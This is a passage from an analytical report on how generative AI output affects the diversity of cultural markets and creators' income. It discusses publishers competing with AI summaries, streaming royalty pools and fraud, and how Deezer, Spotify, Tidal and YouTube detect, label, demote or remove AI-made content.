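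Then model C, a better all-round model, comes out. The first app switches to it because it would earn 45.5. The second app would still earn 40 with model B, but it would earn 42 if it also licensed C, because it would get half of all readers at an average satisfaction of 84. So both apps use model C, and they now run on one model instead of two. Average satisfaction falls to 84, as romance readers gain one point and mystery readers lose three.

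Each app has half the readers before and after the change, so the effective number of apps stays at two. An index based only on market shares would not show the loss.

The loss in the example is only about 1%, and it would disappear if one app could offer both B and C. The incentive to copy is stronger when most people want the same thing. If three-quarters of readers want romance, an app that serves only mystery readers can have at most a quarter of the market, but copying its rival would give it half. In simulations with small image generators, Wei and colleagues found that new models made the market more diverse when they were good at something different, and less diverse when they were strong but resembled the existing leader. Adding platforms usually helped, though Wei and colleagues also give an example in which it lowers users' welfare.

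### Publishers competing with AI summaries

AI can also change what human producers make. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) considers publishers that compete with a free AI summary. Each publisher divides limited space between information that every reader values and information that matters to people with particular tastes. A magazine reviewing a plant-based burger, for example, can write about its safety and nutrition or about how well it suits an environmentally conscious life.

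Liu and Zhu place readers around a circle according to their tastes, much like the buyers on the colour wheel. Each publisher picks a direction on the circle and how much space to give to information for everyone. Liu and Zhu measure the AI's reliability by the chance that its summary is right, and assume that a wrong summary is useless.

Suppose there are two publishers, and readers care equally about general information and their own tastes. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

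| Chance that the AI summary is right | What happens | Space for information that everyone values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | Nothing changes | 71% |
| 15% to 42% | Publishers cut prices for their most loyal readers, and nobody leaves | 71% |
| 60% | About 48% of readers switch to the AI | 56% |

Readers whose tastes lie midway between the two publishers leave first. The publishers had printed so much general information for them, so once they go, each publisher writes more for its loyal readers. The publishers give their existing positions more space rather than taking more extreme ones. With four publishers, general information initially takes up 55% of the space, and an AI that is right 60% of the time attracts no readers.

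The two publishers' work becomes much less alike. If we compare their divisions of space the way we compare embeddings, their similarity falls from 0.42 to 0.11. By that measure the market is more diverse, but readers have fewer facts in common, which is why Liu and Zhu call the change polarization.

They also find that readers' judgements agree less once AI attracts readers. That result assumes that the AI makes its mistakes independently for each person. If many people use the same few models, and those models tend to give similar answers, the people may share mistakes, which would make their judgements more alike.

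The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Liu and Zhu cite figures from hundreds of publishers' websites, where search traffic fell by 36% in 2025 but the total audience fell by only 9%. Revenue from new subscriptions per remaining search visitor rose by 31%. This fits the idea that casual readers leave first, but it doesn't show that the sites now publish less general information.

### Works made for one person

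If a million people each order a novel from a chatbot and nobody else reads it, the effective number of titles is a million. How much the novels differ depends on what people ask for. A thousand people who type the same short request may get much the same story. But the experiments that found heavy repetition gave every model identical requests, and real readers mention their own hobbies, towns and children. The low similarity of 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests suggests that varied requests produce varied work, even from the same few models.

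Personal works should help people whose tastes no publisher serves, but they take away some benefits of reading what others read, such as talking about the ending or finding a review by someone who has finished the book. The effective number of titles is one divided by the chance that two random purchases are the same title, so more diversity in that sense always means that two people are less likely to have read the same thing.

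Even a fairly modest amount of personal reading would make two people much less likely to choose the same book. If a third of what everybody reads were personal, two random choices would both be published books only four times in nine. The chance that they are the same title would therefore fall by 56%, if people spread the rest of their reading as before. It would fall by less if they kept the most talked-about books and gave up the obscure ones, which seems likely for readers who want something to discuss.

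Evidence on how personal works affect shared culture is still indirect. Liu and Zhu cite a survey in which 10% of people worldwide used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier, so some people already get accounts of events that are worded differently from anyone else's. Those accounts can still cover the same event, such as an election, whereas two people with personal novels may have no character or plot in common unless they share the novels.

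## How platforms pay, rank and filter

A million AI-made songs do a musician little harm if nobody hears them and they earn nothing. Streaming services, online shops and video sites largely decide how much attention and money such works get, through what they show and what they pay for.

### A shared pot of money

Most music streaming services put a share of their subscription revenue into a pool each month and divide it according to streams. Suppose the pool is $1 million and subscribers play a billion songs. Each stream pays 0.1 cents, and a singer with 10 million streams earns $10,000. Now suppose AI songs add 50 million streams, perhaps because people leave them on while they sleep, but bring in no new subscribers. The same $1 million is divided among 1.05 billion streams, so each pays about 0.095 cents. The singer earns $9,524, although her fans play her as often as before. The AI songs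 earn $47,619 that would otherwise have gone to her and other musicians.

If payment depended on advertising views or individual sales instead, extra works would reduce other creators' income only if they took some of those creators' audience. The table compares three markets that each start with $1 million of income for human creators.

| How creators earn | Loss to human creators if AI works add 5% to plays or sales | Loss if AI works replace 5% of plays or sales |
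|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed pool | $47,619 | $50,000 |
| Fixed advertising rate per play | $0 | $50,000 |
| Price per sale | $0 | $50,000 |

In practice, advertising falls between the other two. If advertisers have a fixed budget, more plays lower the price of each advert, and the site works much like a pool. Pooled payment may also partly explain why human novels had a smaller sales lead in genres with more Kindle Unlimited books.

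A pool also pays for plays that nobody hears. Suppose a fraudster opens 1,000 accounts at $11 a month and sets each to play a song every minute, day and night. The accounts generate 43 million plays a month, which earn the fraudster over $40,000 for $11,000 in subscriptions. That many plays of one song with no fans would look suspicious, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to about 4,300 each. Generative AI can produce those songs very cheaply. The Next Web (2026) describes this scheme and mentions an American who pleaded guilty to an $8 million version of it.

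### What Deezer and Spotify report

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has run its own AI detector since January 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By April 2026 it was receiving 75,000 a day, or 44% of new tracks, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. Deezer's press release *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put the number at 90,000 a day in June. The 50% in the title is a peak. AI's usual share is just under half if Deezer still receives the roughly 95,000 other tracks a day implied by April's figures. It was still receiving about 90,000 AI tracks a day in October, according to another Deezer press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

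AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, which judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If these figures can be combined, genuine plays of AI tracks may account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. AI tracks would also account for only about 11% to 32% of fraudulent streams, so most streaming fraud would involve other music.

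Deezer attributes AI music's low share of listening to its own policy of keeping every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. StereoNET instead takes the low share as a sign that few people want AI music. The figures show that a platform can receive a lot of AI music and pass on very little of it, but they don't show how much people would listen to if Deezer recommended it.

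*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the roughly 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, which hints at what happens on those services. In the survey itself, which the polling company Ipsos carried out for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. These are different groups, but if they are alike, at least 31% of users have AI music without knowing it. They may not have much of it, because if the newcomers' playlists hold about 500 tracks each, AI tracks could reach 57% of people while making up only one track in 600.

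Deezer sells its AI-music detector to other companies, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. This makes its low figures for listening more believable. Its press releases also cite a more alarming projection, that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. That projection comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, the international body for authors' rights societies, which represents creators. If royalties are paid from a shared pool, AI music would need about a quarter of all paid streams to take a quarter of the money.

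Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. It didn't say how many were made with AI, though people often quote the figure as a count of AI songs. The spam tactics it listed include duplicates, misleading titles aimed at search, and tracks cut very short to collect more payments, all of which are possible without AI. Spotify said that AI makes these tactics easier. It also said that its annual payments to the music industry, which grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, attract people who abuse the system.

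### Limits and fees on uploads

The simplest way to limit the number of new titles is to cap how many each person can release. Since September 2023, Amazon has let self-publishing authors release no more than three a day. The cap requires no judgement about quality or authorship, and it stops anyone from uploading thousands of books in an afternoon. But it still allows over 1,000 titles a year, far more than Coral Hart's 200 romances, and about 3,300 people publishing at the limit could account for all the 300,000 e-books that come out each month. Monthly releases kept growing after the cap was introduced. A much lower cap would affect more people, including publishers putting an old catalogue online, and would give others a reason to open accounts in their relatives' names.

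A listing fee does the same job. On the colour wheel where buyers glance at every print, each listing uses up $10 of their attention. When a print costs four cents to create, the market offers 1,000 of them, although 32 would be best. If the site charges sellers $10 a listing, the number falls to 63, and the total cost to society falls from $10,050 to about $790. (The total excludes the fee, which only moves money from sellers to the site.) Sixty-three is still too many, because sellers also ignore the customers they take from one another. A fee of about $40 would reduce the number to 32.

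Fees would hurt the fraudster too. At $5 a song, his 10,000 songs would cost $50,000, more than he takes in each month, and he would have to pay again each time the service deleted them. A musician with a 12-song album would pay $60. Some distributors that deliver music to streaming services charge a flat yearly fee for unlimited uploads, so each additional song costs nothing.

An upload fee also stops good works with few buyers. The beekeeping mystery that cost $100 to write and brought in $120 would lose money after a $40 fee. Refunding the fee for books that find enough readers would help, but it would also reward faking readers. Platforms could instead charge only for AI use. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that without such fees, less skilled creators would adopt AI in large numbers and drive the best ones off the platform. Unlike an upload fee, this fee works only if the platform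 knows who used AI.

### Labels and disclosure

Labelling AI music lets listeners decide whether to play it. In the Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% agreed that services should clearly label AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, down from 45% a year earlier. Wendel reports that, before the end of 2026, Deezer will add a switch that removes AI tracks from a user's search results.

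Labeling AI music helps only if listeners can't already recognize it. Deezer often cites a test in its 2025 survey in which 97% of people failed to distinguish two AI songs from one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, 12.5% would have passed by guessing at random, so the 3% pass rate suggests that these particular songs were misleading, but three songs are too few to say much about AI music in general.

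Many labels that disclose AI use depend on creators to be honest. Since April 2026, musicians have been able to state in Spotify's credits whether AI contributed to the vocals, lyrics or production. Spotify receives tens of thousands of these credits a day but warns that a song without one may still involve AI. In August it announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that present an invented person as real. The announcement followed complaints from listeners and the success of The Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose creators distributed AI-generated photos of its members (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*).

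Owners of Spotify artist profiles can declare that a profile is an AI persona, but by default Spotify doesn't recommend such artists. Suppose a persona earns $1,000 a month with recommendations and $200 without. An owner who declares it earns $200 a month from the start, while one who doesn't earns $1,000 a month until Spotify's reviewers identify the persona, and $200 after that. The owner's only external incentive to declare it is that the badge shows listeners whether he disclosed it himself.

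Spotify therefore relies heavily on its reviewers. They start with artists above a certain audience size, which is a sensible way to cover most listening, and artists can appeal. But the badge concerns only the artist's identity, so a real singer who generates every song with AI has no badge, while a band that records its own songs may get one if it presents itself with photorealistic AI faces.

### Detection

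Any tool that treats AI work differently depends on identifying that work. Deezer's detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. People usually can't hear these traces, which differ between generators. Deezer reports that the detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. With about 90,000 AI tracks and 95,000 others arriving each day, those rates imply about 180 missed tracks and fewer than ten false alarms a day, or up to about 3,500 false alarms a year. Deezer tags whole albums rather than single tracks to reduce such errors.

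These rates are for generators the detector knows, such as Suno and Udio. Deezer says it has made progress in detecting music from unfamiliar ones, but tracks from a new generator or with deliberately disguised traces could escape detection much more often than two times in 1,000. AI text is harder to detect, and leading detectors caught only 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models. Some AI companies add a watermark or a hidden record of origin to their models' output, but people can remove some of these by editing or screenshotting an image.

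Music that is only partly AI-made is also difficult to label. A detector for fully generated tracks does not flag a human singer over an AI backing, yet the people in the Ipsos survey wanted labels on AI-assisted music too.

### Lower rankings and no pay

Once a service has identified AI work, it can leave the work online and stop recommending it. Demotion is milder than deletion, since fans can still search for the track, and a service can easily reverse a mistake. By August 2026, Deezer had kept more than 42 million tracks out of its recommendations. (Its numbers don't quite fit together. It tagged 13.4 million tracks in 2025, and 90,000 a day for eight months would add 22 million, so perhaps seven million were already in the catalogue.)

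For an unknown musician, though, demotion may be almost as bad as deletion. Since July 2026, Deezer has deleted AI tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months. If the detector wrongly flags a beginner's song as AI, Deezer stops recommending it, and the song may then get no plays for six months and be deleted.

A streaming service that pays musicians from a shared pool can protect human musicians' income by paying nothing for AI streams. If the 50 million AI streams in the earlier example earn nothing, the remaining 950 million human streams share the whole $1 million, at about 0.105 cents each. Even if AI songs replaced human ones, human musicians as a group lose nothing as long as people keep subscribing. On a site that pays from advertising or sales, withholding payment from AI works can discourage people from making them, but it doesn't bring back the audience that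 human works lost.

Tidal, a smaller streaming service, stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music on 15 July 2026. According to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*, Tidal defines this as music in which AI made every component. A song with human-written lyrics or one guitar part played by a person is therefore exempt from the rule. Deezer withholds royalties only from streams it judges fraudulent, so AI songs with real listeners can still earn money there.

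### YouTube's removals

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made reducing "AI slop" a priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Soon afterwards, news outlets reported that YouTube had terminated 16 big slop channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. That count comes from Kapwing, a video-editing software company that had published a list of leading slop channels and later noticed that some were gone. Eleven of the 16 no longer existed and five remained without videos, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) gives Kapwing's count as at least 18. Kapwing couldn't always tell whether YouTube or the channel's owner had removed the videos.

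Two other widely quoted numbers need similar care:

- Kapwing found that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to a new account were AI slop, about three times the rate on YouTube, as Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, reports. A new account has no viewing history, so the test shows what TikTok offers a stranger. Regular users may see much more or much less.
- The detection company Pangram estimated that 41% of long LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*. That is a share of posts, and signs of AI can include a person's own post that a chatbot polished.

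*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes a system in use at an unnamed "major Online Video Platform". The system groups accounts that probably share the same software or origin, then uses embeddings to check whether their videos follow the same template. When enough accounts in a group do, it closes the whole group. Over six months it closed 50,000 groups with 130,000 channels, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, and fewer than 1% of its decisions were overturned. Google hasn't confirmed that the platform is YouTube.

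Looking at groups is a clever way to catch templated videos, because AI can make each video slightly different but the template still shows up across hundreds of them. The low overturn rate is weak evidence that few closures were wrong. Up to 500 groups won a reversal, but that count leaves out people who never appealed or who appealed and lost. If only one in ten wrongly closed groups won a reversal, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. Fstoppers reports a worry that an ordinary media company could resemble a slop network, because its channels share templates and upload schedules.

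Human creators have complained about YouTube's ranking as well as its removals. Some who have made "faceless" videos for years, such as explainers with a voiceover, say that the recommendation system now favours videos with a host on camera, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. A visible face is a poor test of human work, since AI can generate faces and many people prefer not to show theirs. YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like slop. Viewers often can't recognise AI work, so they will make mistakes. Some creators also fear that Google will use the answers to train its own video models.

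### Paying creators to be different

Platforms could avoid having to detect AI content if a payment rule gave people a reason to make what AI doesn't. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models such a rule for content on a single theme, like pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball.

Suppose 100 viewers use a site, 50 of whom want Labradors and 50 Shiba Inus, and 100 artists make one picture each. Half the artists like drawing each breed. In the model, the number of likes for a breed is

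likes = (number of viewers)^*α* × (number of pictures)^(1 − *α*)

When *α* is 0.5, this is the square root of the product of viewers and pictures. More pictures of a breed bring more likes in total but fewer for each picture, because viewers have limited time. An artist earns $1 a like and spends $1 of effort on each picture she draws by hand. She can instead use an AI generator for free, but she can't control the breed, and it draws a Labrador nine times out of ten.

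| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador pictures | 50 | 86 | 65 |
| Shiba pictures | 50 | 14 | 35 |
| Income from a Labrador picture | $1.00 | $0.76 | $0.88 |
| Income from a Shiba picture, before any bonus | $1.00 | $1.87 | $1.20 |
| Pictures drawn by hand | 100 | 5 | 27 |
| Total likes | 100 | 92 | 99 |

With AI, nearly all artists generate their pictures, so most pictures on the site show Labradors and Shiba fans have little to look at. Shiba pictures earn more because they are scarce, but only about five artists find the extra earnings worth a dollar of effort to draw by hand. If the generator drew Shibas slightly more often, about one time in seven, nobody would draw by hand.

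The bonus in the last column is 79 cents for any picture that earns at least $1.20. The site can pay it without knowing how a picture was made, because high earnings identify the kind of picture that AI undersupplies. About a fifth of the bonus money goes to AI pictures that qualify by luck.

Under a result Chaimanowong calls "AI-slop", if the generator's mix of pictures differs from what viewers want, no bonus of this kind can make the mix on the site match their wants exactly. "Slop" here means only too many pictures of the same sort, since every picture in the model is equally good. In the account by Kommers and colleagues, slop also lacks substance.

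A bonus can bring the mix as close as the platform likes to what viewers want, but it can't make the site fully human-made again. In the example, even when the mix is almost perfect, 56 of the 100 pictures are AI-made, because artists who like Labradors still have no reason to draw. If the bonus is too generous, so many artists draw Shibas that the income from each picture falls below the threshold. Nobody then qualifies for the bonus, and the artists stop drawing again.

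The paper also argues that a bonus can raise the platform's profit, but under its formulas this depends on the share of revenue the platform keeps. If the site in the example keeps 40%, the bonus costs it about $27 and brings in about $4 from extra likes. Even a small bonus would pay for itself only if the site kept more than about 64%, and the paper puts typical commissions at 30% to 45%. So a platform that knows how to improve the mix might still have no financial reason to do it.

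Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to a flood of uploads. First, each artist makes at most one picture, so nobody can upload thousands, and AI can increase the number of pictures only by bringing in people who would otherwise have made none. Second, likes come from real viewers. A bonus for high income would benefit the fraudster with 1,000 accounts, who can direct his fake plays to push songs over the threshold.

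### Do platforms want the right amount of filtering?

A site funded by advertising can gain from a worse feed. Suppose a viewer leaves once she has found two videos she likes, and the site shows an advert after every three videos. If half the videos suit her, she watches four on average and sees one advert. If only one in six suits her, she watches 12 and sees four adverts, so the site earns more because she has to sort through more videos. The site loses only if the worse feed makes her visit less than a quarter as often, and that drop could take a long time to show up.

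Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, an opinion piece from August 2026, uses this difference to explain why music services have acted more firmly than YouTube. It cites YouTube's decision that month to count a view as soon as a video starts playing, instead of after 10 to 30 seconds. The change could favour videos that are good only at attracting clicks, though how much it matters depends on whether the count affects pay or recommendations. But in July YouTube had ruled that three kinds of video can't earn money: generic and repetitive ones, emotionally manipulative ones, and those with AI personas. Advertisers don't like to appear beside low-quality videos, so a business funded by advertising also has some reason to filter.

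In the example pool, AI streams took $47,619 from musicians but cost the subscription service nothing, because it pays out the same $1 million whoever made the songs. A streaming service therefore has a reason to protect the pool only if musicians and record companies might withdraw their music, or subscribers might leave. Large record companies, unlike an unknown singer, can credibly threaten to withdraw their music.

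Many platforms also offer their own AI tools. Google built its video generator Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, and the big social media sites pay for slop through their revenue-sharing programmes for creators, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop. The study adds that recommendation systems leave much of the filtering to users, because liking an AI video leads the system to recommend more of them. Spotify has agreed a deal with Universal that would let fans generate covers and remixes of their favourite songs. A company that wants people to use its generator is unlikely to treat all its output as a nuisance.

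Platforms can also filter too much. When a site wrongly deletes a small channel, it loses a few dollars of advertising, but the owner may lose her livelihood. The site therefore has little reason to pay for careful human review. Chaimanowong also cites work by Chen, Ke and Shin (2025) in which the most accurate detector isn't always best for the platform.

Competition should correct some of this, and it is probably stronger in music than in video. The main music services offer much the same songs, and a free tool moves a listener's playlists to Deezer in a few steps. About 53,000 people made that move in October 2026, though nobody knows how many did so to avoid AI music. A YouTube creator can't take her subscribers to another site, and her viewers would find few of their other favourite channels there.
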